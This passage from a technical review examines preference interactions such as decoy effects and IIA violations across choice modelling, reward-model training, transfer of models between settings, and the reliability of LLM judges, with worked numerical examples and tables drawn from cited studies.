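| 95% coffee drinkers, 5% tea drinkers | 86% / 14% | 45% / 9% / 45% | −0.21 |
| Coffee drinkers only | 90% / 10% | 47% / 5% / 47% | 0 |

The cappuccino takes 47% of the coffee drinkers' choices but 9% of the tea drinkers', so tea drinkers make up a larger share of the remaining orders. An analyst who sees only the totals will find a similarity effect. The estimate of −0.43 is correct for the first café as long as its clientele stays the same. It is twice the true value for the second café, and it is wrong as a prediction about any individual customer in all three cafés.

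Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it gives both menus the same mix of people, and the mix itself produces the effect. Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch (2000), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for “Reversal” Effects in Behavioral Research*, showed that pooling can create certain context effects this way and can also create reversals. For example, suppose a decoy raises A's share by 10 points among half the buyers under one goal and has no effect on them under another. Among the other half, it has no effect under the first goal and lowers A's share by 10 points under the second. Across all buyers, the effect goes from +5 to −5 points, although it hasn't reversed for any of them.

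But pooling can't explain every context effect. When a group obeys IIA, adding an option never raises another option's share, so the average over several such groups can't rise. If nobody picks the added option, each of these groups' shares stays unchanged. In Frederick and colleagues' television study, random assignment gave both conditions a similar mix of people, so the decoy that raised one option's share from 33% to 57% must have changed some people's preferences. Pooling is a more plausible explanation for similarity effects, because the added option is good enough to draw many choices away from the others.

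### Telling different tastes from interactions

The usual remedy is a model that lets tastes differ. A latent-class model assumes a small number of groups and estimates the size and the utilities of each. If π_k is the share of people in class k, and P_k is the probability of a choice in that class, the probability of everything one person chose is

P(choices) = Σ π_k × P_k(choice 1) × P_k(choice 2) × …

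A mixed logit replaces the classes with a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution of price sensitivity, and estimates its mean and spread. In *Investigating heterogeneity in brand preferences in logit models for panel data*, Chintagunta, Jain and Vilcassim (1991) applied a model of this general kind to households' purchases and warned that ignoring differences between households biases the estimated effects of marketing on brand choice.

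These models need several choices from each person to separate differences in taste from interactions. With one choice per customer, the café's data consist only of the pooled shares, which would be the same if all customers were alike and the cappuccino made lattes less appealing to them. If there are two equal groups, a customer who has picked latte over tea once will do so again 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is alike. The longer menu provides a second check. With two groups, 44% of the customers who first picked the latte will choose it from the three drinks and 13% will choose tea, compared with 28% and 44% if everyone is alike.

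As in the pet shop example, the analyst also has to know what each person could choose from. *Parameter Bias from Unobserved Effects* points out that differences in choice sets may be confounded with differences in taste if shoppers consider only their favourite brands, and that narrow choice sets may be confounded with the influence of past purchases if shoppers consider only brands they have bought before.

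A model that lets tastes differ can still describe individuals incorrectly. According to a review by Ansari, Chintagunta and colleagues, people can also differ in how erratically they choose and in the form of their utility function, among other ways. The café calculation assumes IIA within each group, but the clusters that Liew and colleagues found differed in their context effects. For people like these, the analyst has to give each class its own interaction terms and estimate them from choices with and without the third option. An analyst who lets only main effects vary could mistake an interaction that some people really have for a result of combining people with different tastes.

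Once an analyst knows the classes, a new person's first few choices help show which class they belong to. In the café with equal groups, a customer who picks latte over tea once has a 90% chance of being a coffee drinker, and a customer who does so twice has a 99% chance. For a café as a whole, reweighting the classes by their shares of its customers gives the right interaction.

### Hidden context in human feedback

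Developers of reward models usually combine the judgments of many annotators without giving the model each annotator's identity as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this identity an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The criterion annotators applied is another example. Some comparisons in an Anthropic dataset concern which answer is more helpful, and others concern which is less harmful.

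With hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an answer to another answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for the Bradley-Terry method, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can assign any scores. Averaging utilities could rank the answers differently. The researchers give the example of an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value other advice 1 point more than advice about the grant, and the remaining 20% value the grant advice 10 points more. The grant advice is worth 1.2 points more on average, but only 20% of users prefer it, so the reward model gives it the lower score.

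The Borda count also makes the ranking of two answers depend on a third. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A reward model trained on all three pairs gives B the highest score. If the training data had contained only A and B, A would have scored higher. This resembles a preference interaction, but it happens during training. Once the model has been trained, removing C from the available answers doesn't change the scores of A and B. The result also depends on the mix of annotators. If 70% of them held the first ranking, A's average would be 70% and B's 65%, so A would win. A developer could therefore get a different ranking by recruiting different annotators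 or adding different answers to the comparisons, even if no individual's preferences had changed.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, their method detected the conflict between the two criteria without information about which one applied to each comparison. A wide range of scores is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which users want which answer.

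### Reward models for people absent from training

Researchers use personalised reward models to study whether interactions hold from one user to another. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) give the example of a developer who collects feedback mainly from college students and deploys the model to preschool children. A student who asks what a star is may want an answer about plasma and gravity, whereas a small child may prefer "a giant glowing ball in the sky". Their model combines facts about the user, such as age, with features of the answer. It can therefore score answers for someone who has never rated any, but its accuracy is limited by how well those facts predict the person's tastes.

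Most recent work instead asks each new user for some comparisons. A common design, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use, has several shared scoring functions φ_k and a set of weights for each user:

score for user u = w_u1 × φ_1(answer) + w_u2 × φ_2(answer) + …

One function might reward brevity and another formality, though training determines what each measures. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights. Cai and colleagues use two functions and train the starting weights so that a small adjustment fits them to a new person. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) infer the weights in a single pass through a network that also estimates how uncertain the person's preferences are.

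*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on four benchmarks. The paper's own method also predicts whether each user would like unlabelled answers and adds the confident predictions to its training data. The table shows how often the models identified the answer that a new user preferred, where guessing would give 50%. A shared model scores answers the same way for every user.

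| Benchmark | New users | Labelled pairs from each | Best shared model | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 100 simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 50 simulated | 10 | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 real | 50 | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19 real | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |

About ten comparisons are therefore enough for some improvement, and more add little. In a version of HelpSteer2 with more varied users, increasing the number of labelled pairs from 10 to 50 raised accuracy on new users only from 65.5% to 66.0%. Such a small gain is plausible for a model that estimates only a few weights per person.

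The size of the benefit is less certain because it depends on how good the shared model is. Xu and colleagues followed Cai and colleagues' procedure for testing on Reddit summaries, and the two teams reported almost the same accuracy for Cai's method on new users, 69.8% and 69.6%. But the teams' own shared models reached 64.3% and 67.8% respectively, so the apparent gain from personalisation was 5.5 points in one test and 1.8 in the other. On PRISM, a collection of real conversations with about six per person, Cai's method reached 65.2% on new users and the shared model reached 64.2%. Several other personalised methods did no better than the shared model.

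Cai and colleagues also report that, on PRISM, one version of their method averaged 65% accuracy over all new users but only 38% over the tenth with the lowest accuracy. Much of that gap could be due to chance. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model is systematically less accurate for particular people.

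Other designs describe the user in words. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write a profile of the user and a list of criteria before scoring answers. For a new user, it averages scores based on their own history with scores based on the histories of similar users, which brought a further gain of about 3%. General-purpose models have difficulty predicting individual tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Larger models were not always better, since a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family in all three domains.

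These tests use only pairs of answers, so none of them measures an interaction between answers. The models of Cai, Xu and their colleagues also score each answer separately, so their predictions for each user satisfy IIA. The simulated users in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 satisfy it too, because each prefers whichever answer has the higher weighted score. A model could therefore reach 100% on those benchmarks and still be wrong about real people whose preferences change when a decoy is added.

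Accuracy on new users is indirect evidence about interactions that come from the mix of people. A model that correctly learned each café customer's tastes would predict a change of −0.43 in one café and −0.21 in the other, even though it contained no interaction. Interactions within a person are much harder to learn. Detecting one can take hundreds of choices, but each new user in Xu and colleagues' main comparison supplied only 9 to 50 pairs. To predict a new user's response to a third answer, a developer would have to estimate it from similar users, and would first need to find out whether people with similar tastes also have similar interactions.

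## Whether flexible models transfer as well as simple ones

A flexible model can learn interactions that a simple one can't represent, but it can also learn peculiarities of its original setting. Liang expects economic models to predict less accurately than machine learning models in the setting they were fitted in, but to transfer better to other settings. The most detailed test of this idea concerns how people value single lotteries. A narrower study, of travellers choosing between overlapping routes, is closer to preference interactions.

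### Three measures of error in a new setting

Andrews and colleagues define three measures. Transfer error is the average error in the target of a model fitted in the source. Normalised transfer error is transfer error divided by the lowest error any of the methods compared achieves when fitted to the target's data. Transfer deterioration is transfer error divided by the same method's error when fitted to the target's data.

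Suppose a model predicts how much money people would accept in place of a lottery ticket. It is off by $6 in the target when fitted in the source, and by $5 when refitted in the target. The best competing method is off by $4. The transfer error is $6, the normalised error is 6/4 = 1.5 and the deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. An analyst choosing between models needs one of the first two measures. Deterioration shows how much a model would gain from new data, so a model that is off by $20 everywhere scores well, with a deterioration of 1, even though its predictions are poor.

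One observed error is weak evidence of how large the error will be in the next setting. An analyst with data from many settings can fit the model in each one and test it in every other. With 44 settings, this gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors are the limits of a forecast interval for the error of a model fitted in one of the 44 settings and tested in a 45th.

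Andrews and colleagues can guarantee that the interval contains the new error at least 81% of the time, rather than the 90% one might expect. Adding a 45th setting would give 1,980 source-target pairs, 88 of which would involve the new setting. About 1,797 of the original errors are below the upper limit. Even if all 88 new errors were above it, 90.8% of the 1,980 would still be below. The new error therefore exceeds the upper limit at most 9.2% of the time, and the same argument applies to the lower limit.

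This reasoning requires the settings to be exchangeable, meaning that the new one could just as well have been any of the others. The guarantee no longer applies if people in all 44 settings picked the best option and people in the 45th must pick the worst. It also fails if researchers tend to run experiments where they expect large effects.

All three measures concern overall prediction, but the same method works for a single parameter. An analyst with estimates of a decoy's effect from 44 settings could pool the differences between every pair. If the 5th and 95th percentiles were −0.4 and 0.4 in log odds, and a source picked at random had an effect of 0.5, the forecast for the estimate in a new setting would range from 0.1 to 0.9. The analyst could expect the decoy to help, but would not know by how much.

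### Lotteries in 44 groups of people

Andrews and colleagues applied the measures to 44 groups of participants from 14 papers, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group. Each answer was the guaranteed payment a person considered as good as a lottery with two possible prizes.

They compared two economic models with two machine learning methods. Their version of expected utility theory has one parameter, which measures how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters and accounts for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions and predicts one value per group. Kernel regression relies mostly on the training lotteries most similar to the one it is predicting.

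When training and test answers came from the same group of people, both machine learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, usually by a small margin. The economic models were more reliable when the training and test answers came from different groups. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Method | Error within a group, relative to the forest | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
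|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The one-parameter model was the least accurate within groups but had the lowest upper limits on error across them. The forest had a smaller error than prospect theory in about 35% of the source-target pairs, but rarely by much. In other pairs, its error was sometimes several times as large as prospect theory's, and in one pair it was more than 30 times as large.

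Thirty of the 44 groups came from a single study of 30 countries, so treating all 44 as separate draws is questionable. The results were similar when Andrews and colleagues treated each paper as one setting, though with only 14 settings the guarantee falls to 65%. They also let the target come from a different mix of settings than the sources. However much the mix was allowed to differ, the worst-case upper limit was lower for prospect theory than for the forest.

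Most of the forest's trouble with transfer came from new lotteries, rather than from quirks it had learned about particular groups of people. The evidence is a study of 30 countries, in which people in 29 countries valued the same 27 lotteries and people in the other valued 23 of those. When Andrews and colleagues used only these groups, the forecast intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. The two ratio measures still differed somewhat, but prospect theory and the forest were closer than before. The forest therefore transferred to new people about as well as the economic models did.

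In a simplified version of their example, the only lottery in the source offers an even chance of $10 or nothing, and people value it at $3. The lottery in the target pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory, fitted to the first lottery, predicts a value just under $11 for the second. A decision tree trained on only that one value predicts $3, even though the second lottery always pays at least $10.

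Andrews and colleagues checked this explanation by predicting the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's from the lotteries alone, without anyone's answers. The squared error of these predictions was 30% of that from the best constant guess. In three groups, every lottery had the same two prizes. When one of these groups was the source, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for other sources. Training on three groups instead of one made the forest's errors much less variable.

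The study concerns single lotteries, so it has no choice sets and no preference interactions. Prospect theory also had an advantage that a logit model without interactions would lack. According to Liang, several studies of lotteries found that economic models were already almost as accurate as flexible algorithms given the same inputs. Where decoys affect choices, a logit without interactions omits that effect. A logit with a fixed bonus for dominating options would be a closer counterpart to prospect theory, and a neural network such as DeepHalo would be closer to the forest.

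If the finding extends to interactions, the range of third options in the source should matter a great deal. Suppose every decoy in the source is slightly worse than A, and every decoy in the target is much worse. A decision tree would predict the same effect for the much worse decoys as it learned from the slightly worse ones. A model with a formula relating the effect to the size of the disadvantage could extrapolate, but it would be right only if the formula still held at larger disadvantages.

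### Overlapping routes in Amsterdam

In July 2018, Amsterdam opened a metro line through its historic centre and reorganised its buses and trams. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* (Dixit, Cats and colleagues, 2023) fitted models to 382,295 morning journeys made before the opening and used them to predict 563,210 journeys made after it.

One of the models included an interaction, which adjusted each route's utility for the parts it shares with other available routes. The adjustment multiplies each leg's share of the route's travel time by the logarithm of the number of available routes that use that leg, then subtracts the total from zero. A route that shares nothing gets 0, and a route identical to one other gets −log 2, or −0.69. A similar term covers shared transfer stops. Adding a route therefore changes the appeal of the routes it overlaps with,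 relative to the rest.

The first term solves the red and blue bus problem when its coefficient is 1. Each bus loses 0.69 in utility, which halves its exponential, so the two buses together attract as many people as one did and two-thirds of commuters still drive.

The table shows how well each model, fitted to the earlier journeys, accounted for both periods. A log-likelihood closer to zero is better.

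| Model | Log-likelihood before | Log-likelihood after | Correct routes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights for bus, tram and metro | −234,899 | −335,470 | 71.2% |
| Separate weights | −233,892 | −330,299 | 71.5% |
| Separate weights and overlap | −233,473 | −330,598 | 71.6% |

Adding overlap improved the fit by 419 points before the opening, far more than two extra parameters could by chance, but worsened it by 299 points afterwards. Other measures of prediction were slightly better or slightly worse. Dixit and colleagues conclude that overlap did not clearly improve predictions and that its definition may be specific to the context.

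The result is weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem. With so many journeys, even a tiny improvement is statistically significant. Including overlap raised the probability the model typically gave the chosen route from 54.2% to 54.3% before the opening, and left it at 55.6% afterwards. Any benefit should be concentrated in journeys with overlapping routes, so an average over all journeys can hide it. The comparison of coefficients before and after the opening also covers only the model without overlap, so the overlap effect may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while errors in the other coefficients cancelled its benefit.

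Giving each type of vehicle its own weights also made the model more flexible, and this flexibility did transfer. Per journey, it improved the log-likelihood about 3.5 times as much after the opening as before. This makes sense for a network where a metro line had replaced trams, because a model with the same weights for every vehicle can't predict how much more or less people mind an extra minute on the metro. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to transfer, which depends on whether those parameters describe something that matters in the new setting.

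### Twenty years of commuting in Toronto

The Toronto surveys give similar results over a longer period. Fox and colleagues started with a model of costs, travel times and constants, then added the number of cars in the household, and finally age and sex. When they used the 1986 versions to predict choices in 2006, the transfer index rose from 0.46 to 0.68 and then to 0.78. Adding the number of cars improved all 12 transfers they tried between survey years.

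Some coefficients changed much less than others. In the most detailed model, the coefficients on travel time and similar features changed by 11% on average between 1986 and 2006, after adjusting for scale. The cost coefficients changed by 37%. The constants, which capture whatever the model leaves unexplained, changed by 276%, and some changed sign.

None of these coefficients is an interaction, but their pattern gives some reason to prefer interactions between features over interactions between named options. A number for how much the metro takes from the tram resembles a constant, because it combines everything about the two that the analyst hasn't measured. An effect of shared travel time is more likely to transfer, although the Amsterdam result shows that it may not.

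Fox (2015), in *Temporal transferability of mode-destination choice models*, tested another kind of flexibility by letting sensitivity to cost and to driving time vary randomly between people. As the café example showed, such differences in taste can produce interactions in total shares even if no individual has any. This improved the fit to the 1986 data by 112 points, but the model did far worse than the version without random variation when applied to 2006. The thesis gives inconsistent figures for the loss, from about 44,000 to 50,000 points, but even the smallest would make the flexible model worse than a crude reference model.

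When the models were transferred from 2006 to 1986, the random variation caused no such failure but barely helped. It improved the fit by 134 points on the 2006 data and by only 4 on the 1986 data. Fox suggests that the flexible models had overfitted, especially the 1986 model, in which sensitivity to driving time varied much more between people than in the 2006 model. A model that exaggerates this variation would also mispredict which commuters switch when a new option appears.

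Flexible models of taste don't always transfer badly. In *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models*, a mixed logit transferred best from Amsterdam to Manchester. But the analysts had rescaled it and updated its constants using information from Manchester.

### Updating part of a model

Fox also pooled the full 1986 survey sample with half of the 1996 sample and compared the resulting models with one fitted to the full 1996 sample alone. The table gives the transfer index for predictions of later years.

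| Data and adjustments | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 only | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Both years, no adjustment | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Both years, one relative scale, separate constants | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Both years, separate scales for groups of coefficients | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Old data helped once the model allowed for differences between the years, but the evidence is mixed. When Fox pooled data from 1996 and 2006 to predict 1986, only the version without adjustments beat the 1996 model. He also cites earlier studies in Toronto and Nagoya, Japan, in which the most recent data alone gave the best fit to individual choices.

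The last row of the table suggests a way to reuse interactions. Fox gave costs, travel times, personal characteristics and constants their own scales. An analyst could treat interactions as another group, keep their relative sizes from the source and estimate one multiplier for them in the target. For a source model with 20 interaction coefficients, the analyst would then estimate one number from the target data instead of 20. A multiplier of 0.5 would halve all the interactions relative to the other coefficients, and a negative multiplier would reverse them all. The method would fail if a new goal strengthened some interactions and reversed others.

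Andrews and colleagues describe how to test this kind of partial transfer. The analyst repeatedly takes some parameters from one setting, re-estimates the rest in another, and builds a forecast interval from the errors. The interval would show whether the transferred parameters are worth keeping.

### Neural networks and choices between gambles

Psychological theory has helped flexible models of risky choice when data were limited. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition in which teams trained models on 210 choices between gambles and predicted how people would choose in 60 new ones. The winning entry was a machine learning algorithm whose inputs included a psychological model's predictions and features based on that model. It predicted a new person's choices about as well as the average choice of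 24 other people did. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th of 20, and its predictions were about as good as the average choice of 15 people. An entry without any machine learning came second and was not significantly worse than the winner.

The organisers drew the new gambles from the same space of problems as the old ones, so the competition was an easy test of transfer. It also doesn't show that theory is still needed when data are plentiful. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, attributed machine learning's difficulties mainly to a shortage of data, and collected more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems. They also built psychological theory into neural networks by first training them on choices simulated from psychological models.

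Researchers then used a large collection of this kind to look for new theories. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes one result, a model in which people mix several known strategies depending on details of the gambles, such as the largest and smallest outcomes.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that part of what such networks learn is specific to the dataset they are trained on. They compared models trained on the large online collection, choices13k, with models trained on other data. The clearest difference was in pairs where one gamble is clearly better because it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. In choices13k, people's choices in these pairs were consistently closer to an even split.

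Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants had simply chosen more erratically. They added structured decision noise to a network trained on laboratory choices, and it then predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them. What the network had learned about preferences in the laboratory was therefore still useful online once the noise was accounted for. Without this correction, an analyst might have proposed a new theory of how people value gambles to explain the effects of inattention.

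These were choices between two gambles, so they can't reveal preference interactions. But if online participants often fail to notice that one option dominates another, a decoy should have less influence on them than on people in a laboratory. A flexible model fitted to one group would then learn an interaction of the wrong size for the other.

### Centaur

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is a much broader attempt to predict human behaviour. They further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants in those experiments better than the specialised psychological models in nearly every case.

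Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on three tasks that differed from those in its training data, and it predicted people's choices well in all three. The first kept the structure of a training experiment but replaced its story about spaceships with one about flying carpets. The second was a gambling task with three options, whereas the training data included a similar task with two. The third involved a kind of logical reasoning that the training experiments had not covered.

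The three-option gambling task measured how well Centaur predicted choices overall. It did not test for interactions, because it did not compare the odds between two options with and without the third. Participants also had to learn what each option paid by trying it, so a third option could change their choices just by giving them something else to explore.

Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy comes from understanding the tasks. Its input includes the person's earlier choices, which often reveal a habit such as repeating the last answer. When critics removed the task description, Centaur still predicted many choices well. Others had it generate whole sequences of choices without a real person's earlier answers, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

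The first criticism matters most when the goal changes. A model that relies on earlier choices and gives little weight to the instructions will adjust slowly when the instructions change from picking the best option to picking the worst. A stricter test would change the instructions before the first choice, so that the model had no earlier answers under the new goal, and would vary whether a decoy was present.

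## Reward models that score answers singly and models that compare them

A reward model built on a large language model can evaluate an answer very flexibly, but it can't learn a preference interaction if it processes only one answer at a time. In the table, x is the prompt, y and y′ are answers, and S is the whole set of answers on offer.

| Kind of model | What it computes | Can A beat B, B beat C and C beat A? | Can C change the odds of A over B? |
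|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | r(x, y) | No | No |
| Pairwise | P(y preferred to y′, given x) | Yes | No |
| Whole list | P(y chosen from S, given x) | Yes | Yes |

A single-score model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so it can score a one-line answer above a full explanation for a user in a hurry and below it for a student. But adding a third answer changes neither score, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds for every prompt.

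Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example of cyclic preferences in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Three raters rank three answers C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C from best to worst. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A pairwise model can assign a 67% probability to each of these preferences, but a model that scores answers singly can't, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for each comparison.

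Such a cycle is not a preference interaction, because a pairwise model gives 67% for A over B whether or not C is available. C can still affect which answer a system picks if the system ranks answers by their average win rates, as the Borda count does. A leads when only A and B are available, but when C is added, all three average 50%. This change comes from the rule for combining the comparisons, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

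Only a reward model that reads the whole list of answers can learn that adding answer C changes the odds of A being chosen over B. It has to learn this from sets of three or more answers, because data on pairs alone can't show how C affects that choice.

### Four answers per query instead of two

*RLHF and IIA* shows how a single-score model can go wrong when its training data violate IIA. One example restates the two-bus problem with messages that guess a person's favourite pet. Adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" should only divide the choices of cat lovers, but a logit model that gives all three messages equal scores also predicts fewer choices of "dog". The same thing can easily happen with longer answers, because the same content can be phrased in many ways.

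Suppose 60% of annotators like one type of answer, 40% like another, and nobody cares which answer of their favourite type they get. Each query shows two answers of the popular type and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. To reproduce these shares, the reward model has to score the less popular type higher, by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. With one answer of each type per query, it would score the popular type higher, by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Adding a second popular answer therefore reverses the ranking, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards the less popular type.

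The paper also derives a general condition. Suppose the language model writes the popular type with probability ζ, and annotators choose among n of its answers. In sets that contain both types, the popular type makes up an average share of

F = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

A reward model with equal scores would predict that annotators pick the popular type with this frequency, F. If they pick it less often, training pushes its score below the other type's. For pairs, F is always one half, so the type most annotators prefer gets the higher score. With four answers and ζ = 0.8, F is 0.66, so the popular type gets the lower score if the majority preferring it is smaller than 66%. The required majority grows as the language model writes popular answers more often.

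The experiment in the paper used a reward model built on PaLM 2, a Google language model, and the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs when it was trained on 800 queries with one answer of each kind. It did worse than chance when it was trained on 800 queries with one short answer and three informative ones. The simulated annotators still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each got only about 23%, while the short answer got 30%.

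This demonstration used one prompt and a deliberately lopsided mix, although other prompts gave similar results. The paper attributes the violation of IIA to pooling annotators with different tastes, as in the café example, and not to any annotator's taste changing with the set of options. On this explanation, a new mix of annotators would change the violation.

The paper suggests converting each four-way choice into several pairwise ones, but warns that this may have its own flaws. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the other three, doesn't help. The 30% who want a short answer each produce three wins for short over informative, while the other 70% each produce only one win for informative over short. Short answers therefore win 56% of these comparisons (0.9 out of every 1.6). Asking annotators to rank all four answers would work, because everyone would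 then contribute three comparisons between short and informative answers.

Inclusive learning, which trains the language model so that its own probabilities serve as the scores, fails even with pairs. Suppose there are 10 possible answers of the popular type and 100 of the other. To match a 60/40 preference, each popular answer must be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. The popular type then gets 15/115 of the total probability, or 13%, if we ignore the penalty for drifting from the original model. Long answers can be phrased in more ways than short ones, so the paper predicts that this method will favour long answers.

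### Which answers the training data contain

As in the Borda count example, a reward model's scores can depend on which answers the developer sampled, even with ordinary pairwise data. Munos and colleagues prove that this happens whenever Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce people's preferences exactly.

The three raters' cycle shows how large the effect can be when the raters and answers stay the same. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, the model correctly predicts that 67% prefer A. If nearly all comparisons involve C instead, A loses to C by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, so the scores imply that B beats A by 4 to 1. The model then predicts that 80% prefer B to A, when only 33% do.

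An ideal pairwise model doesn't have this problem, because it learns the proportion of people who prefer A to B, which doesn't depend on how often the pair appears. Munos and colleagues note that this requires unlimited data and a model that can represent the preferences perfectly. Otherwise, the predictions may still depend on sampling, since they will be worse for pairs that are rare in training. Munos and colleagues expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model, but their experiments on summarising text illustrate their training method and don't test this.

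If the Bradley-Terry model is right, a reward model fitted to unlimited data also doesn't depend on how the answers were sampled. The pairwise model can represent more patterns of preference, so its condition is easier to meet. The result covers only answers that could have appeared in the training data, and it gives no assurance about new users because the proportion who prefer A still depends on who the raters are.

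In practice, sampling is often uneven. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes data that mostly compare two answers and rarely include a third. The third answer can then get the wrong score while the other two are scored accurately.

A cycle has no best answer, so Munos and colleagues train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. For the three raters, this means writing each answer a third of the time. They argue that the equilibrium is also more stable when the users change. In a similar example with three groups of people, a small change in one group's share of the population changes which answer scores highest. A model that maximises reward would then switch from always writing one answer to always writing another, while the equilibrium mix would shift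 only slightly.

### Style in comparisons and in single scores

Developers often use a language model instead of human annotators to judge answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* measured how easily style influences these judges. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judged pairs of answers to chat questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewrites reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared the two answers, but only 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

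When the worse of two answers broke a formatting instruction and sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, but single scores did not. This suggests that single scores are not steadier only because they are less sensitive to all differences between answers. Low sensitivity might still be part of the reason, since single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time when two answers were equally good by design, while judges who compared them declared a tie in 2% to 7% of cases.

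In this experiment, style had more weight when answers were compared than when they were scored singly. Style is a feature of a single answer, so this is a change in a main effect and doesn't show that a third answer would matter.

The judges in that study are also old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. All eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text, did change their verdicts. They were especially sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

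Other researchers consider comparisons more reliable overall. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites evidence that comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments.

### Cycles in AI verdicts

If a judge's verdicts form cycles, no set of scores can reproduce them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles among three chatbots' answers to the same instruction, averaging verdicts over both orders of presentation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) did the same for long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) did so for news summaries.

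| Source | Judge | Rate of intransitive verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3, 70B | 7.6% |
| | Llama 3, 8B | 10.8% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% |

The rates are only roughly comparable because the definitions differ. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A doesn't tie with C. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to random in this respect.

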